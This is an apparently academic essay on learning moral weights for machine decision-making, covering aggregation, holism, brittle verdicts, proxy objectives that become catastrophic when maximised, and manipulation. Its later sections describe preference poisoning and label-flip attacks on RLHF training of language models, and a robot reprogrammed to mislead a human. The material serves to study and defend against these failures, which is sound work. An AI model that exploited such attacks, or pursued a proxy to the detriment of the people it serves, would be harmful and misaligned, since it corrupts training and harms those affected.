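There are practical reasons to doubt that human judgements make good training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to talk from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist remarks. People also favour their own group and associate certain jobs or traits with race and gender without noticing. Asking ethicists instead of the public does not solve this, because studies have found that irrelevant factors sway ethicists' judgements about as much as other people's. This matters for GenEth and normative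 graphs, whose designers rely on experts for verdicts.

Kim and colleagues prefer to derive principles from moral theory and use machine learning only to find the facts those principles make relevant, including people's preferences. They accept that learning moral norms from people is not necessarily a fallacy if independent principles then confirm the norms.

Defenders of learning from judgements can reply that careful judgements are the best evidence we have. Ross held that the convictions of thoughtful people are the data of ethics, as sense perceptions are the data of natural science. We reject some perceptions as illusions, but only because they conflict with better ones, and Ross thought the same of moral convictions. On this view, a judgement is evidence that an act is right but doesn't make it right. The reply assumes that careful judgements tend to be correct, but it is hard to see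 how anyone could defend a moral principle without a similar assumption. Kim and colleagues explain only briefly why they find their principles reasonable.

This reply answers the charge of fallacy, but it supports only judgements that people have reflected on. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants spent a median of six or seven seconds on a controversial pair. In the interviews, a short conversation changed some people's minds about which features mattered at all. A designer who relies on the reply should therefore collect judgements after discussion, ask for reasons, and let people revise their answers.

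The two objections also need different remedies. Collecting more answers helps if people answer erratically, because random slips tend to cancel out, but if most people share a prejudice against obese patients, it only measures that prejudice more precisely.

### Merging different people's weights

Even careful, well-informed people disagree, but a hospital can have only one policy. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish moral aggregation, which combines the considerations that bear on an option, from social aggregation, which combines different people's judgements. They argue that using social aggregation to avoid choosing a moral theory only moves the moral choice, because somebody still has to decide whose views count, how to record them and which rule should merge them.

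A small example shows how much depends on the rule. Three people say how many extra years of life would outweigh a patient having dependents. Two think dependents should not count at all, and the third says 15 years. In both cases below, patient A has dependents and patient B does not, but B would gain more years.

| View | Value of having dependents | B gains 3 more years | B gains 8 more years |
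|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 years | B | B |
| Second person | 0 years | B | B |
| Third person | 15 years | A | A |
| Average of the three | 5 years | A | B |

None of the three people thinks that dependents are worth five years, and none gives the same pair of verdicts as the average. In the first case, the average also goes against two of the three. Taking the median value, or letting the three vote on each case, would choose B both times and leave the third person with no influence. Whether averaging or voting is fairer is a moral question. Unlike voting, averaging gives weight to how strongly people feel, but this also gives them a reason to exaggerate.

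Averaging people's Bradley-Terry weights involves another, less obvious choice, which is whether to rescale the weights first. People who answer erratically get smaller weights, so a plain average gives them less influence than people who answer consistently. If a designer first rescales everyone's weights to the same overall size, someone who answered almost at random has as much influence as someone who thought hard about every pair.

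Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, worry that averaging everyone into one profile loses minority views. They propose sorting people statistically into a few groups, each with its own weights. To make a decision, the system scores each option for every group, multiplies each score by the group's share of the population, and adds up the results. In the example, two-thirds of people would be in a group that ignores dependents and one-third in a group that values them at 15 years. Patient A would then beat B in the first case by 2 years, the same margin as with averaged weights. The margins match because adding up scores by group share is equivalent to averaging the weights whenever the scores are weighted sums on a common scale. Keeping the groups separate does preserve a record of the disagreement, which a system could show to whoever makes the final decision.

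Martinho and colleagues adapted their formula from a theory of moral uncertainty that weights each moral theory by how likely the decision-maker thinks it is to be correct. They replaced that likelihood with the share of the population that holds the theory. This again infers an "ought" from an "is", because a theory can be popular without being likely to be correct.

No merging rule is free of such problems. Baum and Slavkovik cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that, with at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet three modest conditions together. The rule must follow any preference that everyone shares, rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and let no single person dictate the result. Averaging weights avoids Arrow's result because it uses more than rankings, but it requires somebody to decide that one person's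 15 years means the same as another's.

The majorities that a merging rule relies on can also be fragile. In the controversial pair described earlier, 53% of all answers favoured the first patient, while individuals changed from their usual answer about 14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to be certain which patient people prefer.

Baum and Slavkovik add that some decisions should not go to a collective rule. Someone who objects to nudity may want their own phone to block nude images, whatever other people find acceptable. But a kidney can go to only one patient, so people cannot each apply their own rule. Even there, they suggest, a doctor's professional role might give them the standing to block a decision.

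## Changed context, missing facts and new cases

Even a program whose weights every judge accepts can get a new case wrong if a familiar fact counts differently in that case, or if the program is not given a relevant fact.

### Facts that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of holism about reasons. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, starts with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the fact that it looks red is a reason to believe it is blue. The drug removes your original reason entirely rather than outweighing it.

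Reasons for action seem to behave the same way. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour if you want to protest against a law that interferes in private life. Wiping a torturer's brow is considerate, but that gives you no reason to do it. Dancy sees no grounds for thinking that moral reasons work differently from others.

One reply is that facts like illegality matter only because of more basic reasons, which never change. Ross's duty to keep promises would be one of these. Dancy's counterexample is a promise not to keep your next three promises. Once you have made it, it is hard to say that your next promise gives you any reason to keep it.

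The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes holism as claiming only that any reason could count differently in some other case. Some facts may still count the same way every time in practice. A weight learned in one hospital may therefore work well there for years, but if holism is true, we can't assume it will work as well in a different setting.

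In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) attacked the related assumption that a factor makes the same contribution wherever it appears. He was criticising an argument by James Rachels about two men. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his, but finds the boy already unconscious under water and lets him die. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

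As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Kagan objected that Rachels's reasoning works only if a factor that matters must make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. Someone could describe another pair, differing only in that one case is killing and the other is letting die, in which killing seems far worse. Rachels's reasoning would then imply that killing is both worse and not worse than letting die. Kagan also asked why factors should add up rather than, for example, multiply. A factor that doubles another reason's weight adds 10 when that weight is 10, and nothing when it is 0.

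A plain weighted sum relies on Rachels's assumption that a factor has the same weight in every case. If it learned from bathtub cases to give the difference between killing and letting die a weight of 0, it would also ignore that difference in hospital cases.

*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) defends addition by arguing that many of the counterexamples count overlapping parts twice. For example, Kant held that happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if they are vicious, so no single weight for happiness fits his view. But sums can reproduce Kant's ranking if they avoid double-counting and the parts include conditions such as "this person is happy or not virtuous".

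Sums of this kind can also reproduce almost any other ranking, which is a problem for a learning program. Brown's scheme has as many basic parts as there are complete descriptions of a case, so ten independent yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 parts. With that many numbers to adjust, the program can learn nothing from the judged cases about a case that nobody has judged.

### Default weights and what they cost

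In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2022) accepts holism but argues that reasons still have weights. Physical weight also depends on context. A phone, for example, weighs less in space. But physical weight depends on only a few features of the context, and once those are fixed, so is the weight. Similarly, Tucker gives each reason a default weight and explains every departure from it by modifiers and by facts that switch reasons on or off. Alcaraz and colleagues adopt this view, which succeeds as a reply to Dancy.

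Normative graphs can represent a fact that counts for an action in some contexts and against it in others, although none of their formulas makes a weight negative. Suppose you are deciding whether to join a banned march. The designer can enter the ban twice, as a reason against marching with a weight of 3 and as a reason for marching with a weight of 2. The law's injustice would undercut the first reason, and its justice would undercut the second. The designer therefore has to think of four entries to represent one fact.

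Tucker also allows for enablers, which give weight to a fact that has none by default. In a normative graph, an amplifier can act like an enabler only under the additive formula, where an amplifier of weight 2 raises a reason's weight from 0 to 2. The other three formulas multiply the default weight, so a weight of 0 stays 0.

Whether a fact is a modifier or a further reason can matter a great deal in new cases. Tucker discusses a choice between saving your spouse and saving two strangers. Suppose, using invented figures, that each life has a weight of 10. Your marriage might double the weight of your spouse's life, or it might be a separate reason of weight 10 for helping your spouse. Either way, each option has a total weight of 20, and you may save your spouse. Tucker prefers the first account because a loving spouse cares more about one person, rather than adding the marriage's value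 to that person's value.

Now suppose that your spouse only has a broken leg, with a weight of 2, and that one stranger is dying, with a weight of 10. If the marriage doubles weights, saving the stranger comes first by 10 to 4. If the marriage is a separate reason with a weight of 10, treating the leg comes first by 12 to 10, which is a bad answer. An amplifier in the additive formula gives the same result because it also adds 10. Two programs could give the same answer to the original life-and-death choice and very different answers about the leg.

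The number of modifiers also grows quickly as reasons are added. In another of Tucker's examples, a benefit to either Bert or Ernie has a weight of 10 if he is the only one who can benefit, but benefiting both has a weight of 18. Tucker keeps the weights additive by letting each benefit attenuate the other, so that each has a weight of 9. This takes two attenuators for two people but 90 for ten people, because each of the ten reasons is attenuated by the other nine.

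Suppose a designer fits the attenuators to the cases with one and two people and uses the same weight for every further pair. The table shows the total weight of helping more people under each formula.

| People helped | Additive (f1) | Multiplicative (f2) | Mixed (f3 and f4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 30 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 38.7 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 27.0 | 64.3 |
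| 50 | 0 | 2.9 | 77.6 |

All the formulas fit the first two rows exactly. But under the additive formula, helping ten people matters no more than helping one, and helping twenty doesn't matter at all. Under the multiplicative formula, helping fifty hardly matters. Only the mixed formulas give values that keep rising, and those values never pass 90. Alcaraz and colleagues found that the choice of formula hardly affected accuracy, but their test cases came from the same graph as the training cases, so that result doesn't cover groups larger than those in the training cases.

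### Modifiers that nobody drew

Dancy doubts that a reason's fixed contribution can be measured. He compares asking how much a fact would count if it were the only relevant one to judging a footballer by imagining the match with no other players on the field. Tucker answers that default weights, like electrons, can't be observed directly but can be inferred from what they explain. We work out the weights from which acts are permissible across a wide range of cases, as a learning program does.

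The inference depends on having noticed all the modifiers. Tucker warns that if we overlook an amplifier, we may overestimate a reason's default weight. Suppose that a promise has a default weight of 2 and that solemnity raises it to 3. If all the promises in the training cases are solemn and the graph has no entry for solemnity, the program will infer a default weight of about 3. It will then recommend keeping a casual promise even when a competing reason of weight 2.5 should outweigh it.

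Adding the missing exceptions may take a long time. Dancy describes a defender of principles who begins with "you promised", adds "and the act is not immoral", then "and nobody forced you to promise", and has no obvious place to stop. The 2,450 possible links between 50 reasons, mentioned earlier, don't include exceptions to the links themselves. If any of the other 48 reasons could supply an exception to each link, there are 117,600 more possible links.

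Tucker argues that a reason's weight can depend on only finitely many features of the context, since otherwise it would be too unstable for "weight" to be the right word. That is enough to defend the theory, but a designer also needs those features to be few and needs to know which ones they are.

### How far a verdict is from changing

A verdict is brittle if a small change in the weights or the facts would alter it. One measure of this is the margin, the difference between the totals of the best option and the next best. With all seven facts in the cake example, giving the cake away wins 4 to 2, so the margin is 2. The table shows how much each weight would have to change, on its own, to produce a tie under the additive formula.

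| Entry | Weight | Weight that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Your pleasure | 2 | 4 |
| Your niece's hunger | 3 | 1 |
| Her pleasure | 2 | 0 |
| The theft | 3 | 5 |
| Her regret | 2 | 0 |
| The release | 3 | 0 |
| The promise | 2 | none |

Only the first two entries can reverse the verdict on their own. The next four can at most reach a tie, at the end of the program's search range of 0 to 5. The weight of the promise makes no difference while the release cancels it. Under the other three formulas, errors about the theft are less likely to change the verdict. Regret divides the theft's weight by 3, so that weight would have to rise to 9.

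The danger is greater when several small errors combine. If your pleasure and the theft are each 0.4 too high, and her hunger, pleasure and regret are each 0.4 too low, the options tie at 2.4, even though each error is less than a tenth of the range. In a graph with 50 active reasons and no modifiers, errors of 0.04 could close the same margin if they all favored the wrong option.

A margin therefore means little unless it is compared with the uncertainty in the weights. In a plain sum, doubling every weight doubles the margin without making any verdict more secure. If five active weights are each within 0.1 of their true values, their errors can shift this margin by at most 0.5, which is too little to change the verdict.

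Without the release the options tie, so the margin is 0 and even rounding a learned weight could decide the verdict.

### Reasons that vanish all at once

The margin doesn't show when an undercutter could cause a jump, because an undercutter with any positive weight cancels a reason completely. Suppose the promise was a serious one with a weight of 5. If the release has a weight of 0.001, it cancels the promise, and giving wins by 4 to 2. Lowering the release's weight to 0 restores the promise, which adds 5 to the total for eating, and eating wins by 7 to 4.

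The search almost never gives an undercutter a weight of exactly 0, but attenuators can reduce its weight to 0. Suppose your mother released you from your promise reluctantly, and her reluctance attenuates the release, which has a default weight of 3. Under the additive formula, if her reluctance has a weight of 2.9, the release keeps a weight of 0.1 and still cancels the whole promise. At 3, the release has no weight left, so the promise regains its full weight.

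Under the other three formulas, the release keeps a weight of 3 ÷ (1 + reluctance), which is always above zero, so no amount of reluctance can restore the promise. Only a second undercutter can do that, such as the discovery that you lied to get the release.

Neither result matches the intuition that a reluctant release only weakens the promise. A designer could capture that intuition by drawing the release as an attenuator. But then a wholehearted release would never fully cancel the promise under the last three formulas, and under the additive formula it would do so only if it weighed at least as much as the promise.

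The training cases may not help either. If none of them combines a release with reluctance, the verdicts don't determine which weighs more. Both weights start at 2.5, so reluctance exactly cancels the release under the additive formula. Once the search replaces either weight with a random one, there is an even chance that the promise counts again.

### Reasons missing from the list

When a graph has no entry for a reason, the program treats it as if its weight were 0. Freedman and colleagues, for example, left out whether a kidney patient has dependents. The people who chose between the study's imaginary patients never saw this information, so their choices don't show how much it mattered to them. Even a model that predicted all their choices correctly could be wrong about a patient with three small children.

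In a single choice between two given options, one missing reason can do only limited harm. Suppose the cake graph left out the niece's hunger, which has a weight of 3. Eating the cake would win 2 to 1, although the true totals are 2 for eating it and 4 for the other option. A missing reason can reverse a verdict only if its weight exceeds the margin calculated without it. The loss is then the difference between that weight and that margin, here 3 − 1 = 2.

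The harm can be much greater when a machine searches many possible plans for the one that scores best on an incomplete list. In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled this problem with a machine that pursues a proxy, or stand-in, for human value, which consists of several attributes. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), they found conditions under which every proxy that lacks one attribute is catastrophic.

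A small invented example shows how this can happen. A care robot divides ten hours between giving medication and keeping a patient company, and the true value of its day is

value = ln(hours on medication) + ln(hours of company)

Splitting the ten hours evenly between medication and company is worth 3.22. If the robot's goal includes only medication, the robot will move towards ten hours of medication and no company. The value is 2.20 at 9 hours of medication and 1 hour of company, and −2.30 at 9.99 hours and 0.01 hours. It keeps falling without limit as company approaches zero.

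The collapse happens only if the two activities compete for the same hours, the robot can push its goal to the extreme, and the value of company can fall without limit. If we replace the logarithms with square roots, the robot's favourite plan is worth 3.16 and the best plan is worth 4.47, which is a loss but not a catastrophic one.

A proxy can be sensitive to everything people value and yet be simpler than human values. A weighted sum that includes every reason but leaves out the modifiers is an example. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* finds a condition under which some proxies of this kind are still catastrophic.

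The risk also depends on how capable the machine is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe, and would do better to ignore the proxy, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But the paper also proves that if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy improves on the present situation, however little information a proxy can contain. A short list of reasons might therefore be useful in a program that reminds patients to take their pills but dangerous in a program that runs a hospital.

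These results concern the worst outcomes, but pursuing a proxy does not always lead to them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the true goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy, and considers only outcomes where the proxy exceeds a threshold. As that threshold rises, the true goal reaches its maximum in the best case and falls to its minimum in the case the paper calls strong. The result depends on how the discrepancy behaves at extreme scores, and testing ordinary cases reveals little about that behavior.

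### Reading the case

Even a complete list of reasons can't be used until someone or something decides which of them apply. In the cake example, the program has to be told that the niece stole the toy and sincerely regrets it. Whether she stole the toy or borrowed it without asking is partly a moral question, as is whether her regret is sincere. Whoever describes the case therefore makes some of the moral decision before the program adds up the weights.

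We can see how much depends on this by removing one fact at a time from the full cake case without changing the weights.

| Missing fact | Eating | Giving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | give |
| The promise | 2 | 4 | give |
| Your pleasure | 0 | 4 | give |
| The theft | 2 | 5 | give |
| Her pleasure | 2 | 2 | either |
| Her regret | 2 | 2 | either |
| The release | 4 | 4 | either |
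| Her hunger | 2 | 1 | eat |

Four of the seven possible omissions change the verdict. Even with perfect weights, a program that has an independent 5% chance of missing each fact will detect all seven about 70% of the time. It will reach the right verdict about 83% of the time, find a tie 12% of the time, and recommend eating the cake 5% of the time.

The program is more likely to miss a fact in a larger case. With 50 facts and the same 5% chance of missing each, it would detect them all in only 8% of cases. Cutting the chance to 1% raises this to 61%. Many of the remaining errors would be harmless, but missing one undercutter is enough to restore a reason that should have no weight.

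In the March 2026 doctoral thesis *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff argues that we cannot trust AI systems to respond properly to moral reasons across a wide range of situations, because they lack the skill of "seeing" which features of a situation matter morally, a skill that nobody has written down as rules. Graff thinks systems with this ability may still be feasible in limited domains.

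The argument is strongest against programs that depend on written rules. A language model learns from examples, so the lack of a rulebook doesn't by itself show that it can't learn to identify what matters. Experiments are needed to test whether it does so reliably. The kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues doesn't answer this question, because they gave the models descriptions that already picked out the relevant features. A more direct test would use ordinary stories, compare the facts a model extracts with those careful readers find, and then reword each story without changing its events. If the extracted facts changed with the wording, the verdicts could change too, even with the same weights.

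Graff also develops a formal model, numeric default logic, that attaches numbers to facts as well as to the rules that lead from facts to conclusions. A designer could use these numbers to record the probability a program assigns to each fact. If it assigns a 60% probability to your mother having released you, the original promise counts for 40% of its weight of 2, or 0.8, and giving still outweighs the alternative by 4 to 2.8. A small change in the probability then changes the totals only slightly.

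Averaging can also hide what the decision depends on. If the serious promise has weight 5 and there is a 50% chance that your mother released you from it, eating averages 4.5 and wins by half a point. Its true total is 7 if she released you and 2 if she didn't, and you could find out which by asking her.

A program can identify such questions by switching each fact on or off in turn and recalculating the verdict. In the cake case, this takes seven recalculations and identifies the niece's hunger, pleasure and regret and the mother's release as the facts to confirm. A graph with 50 facts takes 50 recalculations, or 1,275 if the program also tries every pair. Trying pairs is useful because two errors together can change the verdict in a way that neither does alone. In the cake case, leaving out either the regret or the release produces a tie, but leaving out both produces the verdict that you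 must eat the cake. The check cannot find a fact that has no entry in the graph.

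## How weights, labels and inputs can be manipulated

The failures described so far can happen without anyone wanting a wrong verdict. But patients, hospitals, manufacturers and campaigners often care which way a verdict goes, and some of them can change the list of reasons, the training judgements, the stored weights or the description of a case.

### One reason listed several times

Whoever draws the graph can strengthen a reason without changing its weight by listing it more than once. In the full cake case, giving wins by 4 to 2, where the 2 is your pleasure in eating. Suppose a designer who wants you to eat the cake splits that pleasure into three (the taste, the texture and the treat), each of weight 2. Eating now scores 6, so the verdict is that you must eat the cake even though your niece is hungry, and no single weight looks odd.

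Under Alcaraz and colleagues' formal definition of a normative graph, entering the same fact twice, with the same target and the same effect, adds nothing to the graph. But the program handles facts only as labels, so someone can still enter a reason twice by rewording it. For example, "it tastes good" and "you would enjoy it" count as two different facts.

Learning from honest verdicts can undo some of the damage done by splitting a reason. If the three pleasures always occur together, the verdicts constrain only the sum of their weights, and a good fit will bring that sum back to about 2. But every weight starts at 2.5, so the three entries start with a combined weight of 7.5, and training won't reduce it if the training cases don't test it. Splitting a reason into three also raises its maximum weight from 5 to 15.

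A copy of a reason can also still count after an undercutter cancels the original. Suppose the graph lists your promise to your mother and, separately, her expectation that you will keep it, each with a weight of 2. If the designer links her release only to the promise, the expectation still counts, so eating scores 4 and ties with giving.

A reviewer can look for entries that nearly always appear together, merge them and recalculate. If the verdict changes, the designer should have to explain why the entries should count separately. Sometimes there is a good explanation. For example, your niece's hunger and her pleasure are different reasons to give her the same slice of cake. Deciding which entries overlap is a moral judgement, so it should not be left to someone who benefits from the result.

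### Exaggerated views

People who supply the training judgements can exaggerate. In the earlier example, three people valued a patient's having dependents at 0, 0 and 15 extra years of life, which averaged 5. If the third person claims 45 years instead, the average rises to 15, the value they actually hold. The other two can respond by each claiming that dependents should count against a patient by 22.5 years, which brings the average back to 0 but leaves nobody reporting what they think. The median is harder to move, since it is 0 whether the third person says 15 or 45.

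People do misreport their preferences strategically when they can see how. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had groups of five people divide a fixed budget among three public projects. When the rule was to average the proposals and the best strategy was easy to see, participants largely voted for extremes. Under a rule based on medians, more of them voted truthfully, though fewer than the theory had suggested. In two of the four set-ups, one voter could have obtained their ideal budget under the median rule by misreporting, but the right misreport was hard to work out and no participant found it.

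Voters keep exaggerating even when the most extreme answers are discarded before averaging, unless the trimming is very heavy. Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023) show this both mathematically and experimentally in *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*. The heaviest trimming leaves only the median.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied averaging people's full sets of weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues had proposed for the traffic dilemmas. Their model has a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Suppose that 70% of people care only about years of life gained and 30% care only about dependents, with both features on a common scale. If everyone reports their weights honestly, the average weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The minority then gets its preferred decision in about 26% of the cases where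 the groups disagree, slightly less than its 30% share. If the groups' weights are more sharply opposed, at an angle of 150 degrees instead of 90, that figure falls to about 13%.

Now suppose the majority exaggerates and reports a weight of 0.90 for years and −0.43 for dependents, as if having children counted against a patient. The average weight of dependents is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, or about 0, and the majority wins every disputed case. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can do this whatever the minority reports, so the majority wins every disputed case in any stable outcome. If the groups are almost directly opposed and similar in size, there is no stable outcome, because one side can always gain by changing its report.

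The model assumes that people know roughly what everyone else thinks and have something to gain. Neither assumption clearly holds for the Moral Machine, where visitors judged 13 dilemmas per session, out of some 18 million answers in total, and the result did not control any real car. Both would be more plausible for a committee of five doctors setting a hospital's weights. The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the people who label training data as strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers.

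Labellers who only choose between pairs of patients can't state an exaggerated number, but they can answer as if they had different weights. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model this kind of misreporting in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their worst case, a single dishonest labeller ruins the result for everyone by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. They prove that with k labellers, a method that never rewards lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which shows that such a method must either follow one fixed person's preferences or choose between two fixed options.

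The proposed remedy is to estimate each labeller's weights separately, along with the uncertainty in them, and take the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic of the plausible medians. Labellers then gain little by lying, provided each has judged a wide enough variety of cases. But the guarantee assumes that policies exist for every combination of average feature values within fixed limits. Moral dilemmas often violate this assumption. For example, a hospital with one kidney can't independently choose how many years of life it will add and how many dependents it will help.

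Feffer and colleagues point out another drawback of taking the median of each weight. In their two-group model, the majority always wins, even if everyone is honest. They also consider picking one person at random and using that person's weights. Under this lottery, nobody gains by lying, and a minority of 30% gets its way 30% of the time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also uses this lottery as its main example of a method that is safe from strategic reports. But even if the lottery is fair over many draws, a hospital would probably struggle to defend it to the family of a patient who lost.

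### False answers that all push one way

People who exaggerate want the system to adopt their own views, but someone who plants false answers may simply want a particular group to lose. Alcaraz and colleagues ran an experiment that replaced training verdicts at random, but simple arithmetic can show why it offers little reassurance about planted answers.

Deliberate errors in labels can distort weights more than the same number of random errors. Suppose 100 people say whether one reason outweighs another, and 70 of them honestly say yes. If a fault reverses 20 answers at random, about 14 will be yeses and 6 will be noes, which leaves a majority of 62 to 38. If a manipulator reverses 20 yeses, the result is a tie, and reversing one more gives the noes a majority of 51 to 49. In the Bradley-Terry model, the random errors reduce the difference between the two reasons' scores from 0.85 to 0.49,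 and the 20 deliberate ones reduce it to zero. Random errors do little harm if they shrink all the weights in proportion, but one-sided errors change the proportions.

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) tested this on simulated people with known weights. They study training language models on people's choices between answers, which uses the same Bradley-Terry model. They made some choices more likely to be reversed than others, depending on a feature unrelated to the simulated person's true preference. The table shows the average angle between the learned and true weights. An angle of 0 degrees means the proportions are exactly right, and 90 degrees means the learned weights are unrelated to the true ones.

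| Share of answers reversed | Ordinary fitting | Luo and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 14° |
| 20% | 24° | 22° |
| 30% | 37° | 36° |
| 40% | 58° | 59° |

With correct answers the angle was 9 degrees. The defence, which reduces or reverses the influence of answers that the fitted model strongly contradicts, helped only slightly. At 40%, none of the tested methods recovered the true direction. These results are for skewed features, where most values are low and a few are very high. When the features followed a bell curve, the same kind of reversal did no more harm than random errors. The number of a patient's dependents is skewed, so a kidney model would not have that protection.

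Finding the false answers afterwards is also difficult, and Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well anyone can do it. Suppose an answer is as likely to be reversed as not, and we somehow know the person's true weights. If the two options differ in score by d, the best possible guess about whether this answer was reversed is still wrong with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^d)

For a difference of 3, that is about 5%. For a difference of 0.6, as between the two kidney patients in the earlier example, it is about 35%, not much better than chance. False answers therefore look just like honest ones in close calls, which are the most informative comparisons. When the reversals affected only clear-cut choices, the defence caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of correct answers.

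*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) reports an earlier proof that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original data set. An attacker would therefore need far more of them to corrupt a collection of 18 million answers than to corrupt GenEth, whose principle for assisted driving came from four cases. Attackers can also change existing answers. For a common type of model, the paper shows that reversing one answer shifts the direction of learning by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far.

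Defenders can also use this property. In a Bradley-Terry model, the shift from reversing a label equals the difference between the two patients' features, so comparisons between very different patients have the most influence. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) ranks comparisons by how much a reversal could matter, without trying to guess which are false, then removes the most influential ones or reduces their effect. This also discards or weakens honest answers that carried a lot of information.

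*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested labeling errors designed to evade a method for detecting bad labels. These were generally harder to handle than uniform random errors, but in one simulated walking task the program performed better with them.

One-sided errors can also arise without a manipulator. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions may shift many labellers' judgements in the same direction. Averaging the labels would not remove this shift, and the labellers' agreement would make the data look reliable. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis, but they have not yet shown that the shift occurs.

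Data cleaning also allows manipulation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Whoever decides which labellers are too unreliable to keep can therefore change many verdicts without falsifying any answers. Comparing the weights learned with and without each group of labellers would show how much that decision matters.

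### Changing one line of a robot's program

Anyone who can edit the file that stores the finished weights can change the verdicts without changing the reasons or the training cases. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that a small change can be enough.

Researchers staged a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two humanoid robots, each 60 cm tall, stood in an arena with two marked spots serving as buttons. One robot played a human who doesn't know which button is correct and sets off towards one of them. The other played an assistant whose program had that information. About once a second, this program simulated five actions: staying put, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up and scored each robot from 0 to 1, with higher scores for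 finishing further from the wrong button. It then selected the action with the highest total, if the best and worst totals differed by more than 0.2.

Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line that calculates the total.

| Version | Total | Human heads for the wrong button | Human heads for the right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | the human's score | points to the right button | does not interfere |
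| Competitive | the robot's own score | goes to the right button itself | goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | minus the human's score | does nothing | points to the wrong button |

All three versions are weighted sums of the same two scores. The weights for the human and the robot are 1 and 0 in the ethical version, 0 and 1 in the competitive one, and −1 and 0 in the aggressive one.

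Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build, and that legislation should be used to prevent misuse. They consider making each robot check its rules against a secure server and disabling it if the check fails, but doubt this would stop a determined designer or hacker.

The experiment is good evidence that a small edit can reverse a machine's behaviour, but weaker evidence that work on ethics is to blame. To mislead someone, the aggressive robot has to predict where they are going and how they will react to a gesture, which any competent assistant must also be able to do. The ethical layer mainly makes the edit easier by putting the machine's priorities in one place.

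A normative graph is a little harder to reverse, because its weights can't be negative. Someone who could edit only the weights could remove a reason's influence by setting its weight to zero, but couldn't make a reason for an action count against it. Changing the reason's label from "for" to "against" would do that, and making the program choose the lowest total instead of the highest would reverse its whole ranking of options.

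Smaller edits are more worrying because they can pass a test. In the earlier example with reasons a, b and c, an employee could raise the weight of c from 2 to 100, and the program would still reproduce every training verdict. Comparing the weights with a protected copy of the originals would reveal the change.

### Patients who fit the weights

Most people affected by a system can influence the facts it receives, even though they can't edit its weights. In the earlier kidney example, patient A scored 2.1 and patient B, who had no dependents, scored 1.5. If B claims to support an elderly parent, B's score rises by 0.8 to 2.3 and B gets the kidney.

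Lying about an input is the simplest case of manipulation. It is harder to judge somebody who changes a real fact because the system rewards it. This has happened in organ allocation, under priority rules that people wrote by hand. Until 2002, American patients with chronic liver disease could move up the waiting list by being in intensive care, and their own transplant centre could put them there. A reform replaced this criterion with a score based on blood tests, and the use of intensive care for patients on the list fell sharply. In October 2018, new American rules for donor hearts ranked patients on a temporary balloon pump above stable patients with a long-term implanted pump. Doctors then began using balloon pumps much more often in patients waiting for a heart.

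Neither change proves deception. A doctor who believes that a patient urgently needs a heart may in good conscience choose the treatment that the rule rewards. But a balloon pump had mainly been a sign of how ill the patient was, and after the change it was also a sign of how the doctor had responded to the rule. A weight learned from the earlier cases would therefore be too high for the later ones, even if it had been exactly right at the time.

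The clearest sign of manipulation is a sudden rise in a feature soon after it starts to count. If the system uses thresholds, such as five years on the waiting list, another sign is a cluster of cases just above the threshold. Both can show that people are responding to the rule, but not which people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes the same problem in content moderation, where users adapt what they post to get past a filter. In both settings, the system changes the cases it later receives.

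### Publishing the weights or keeping them secret

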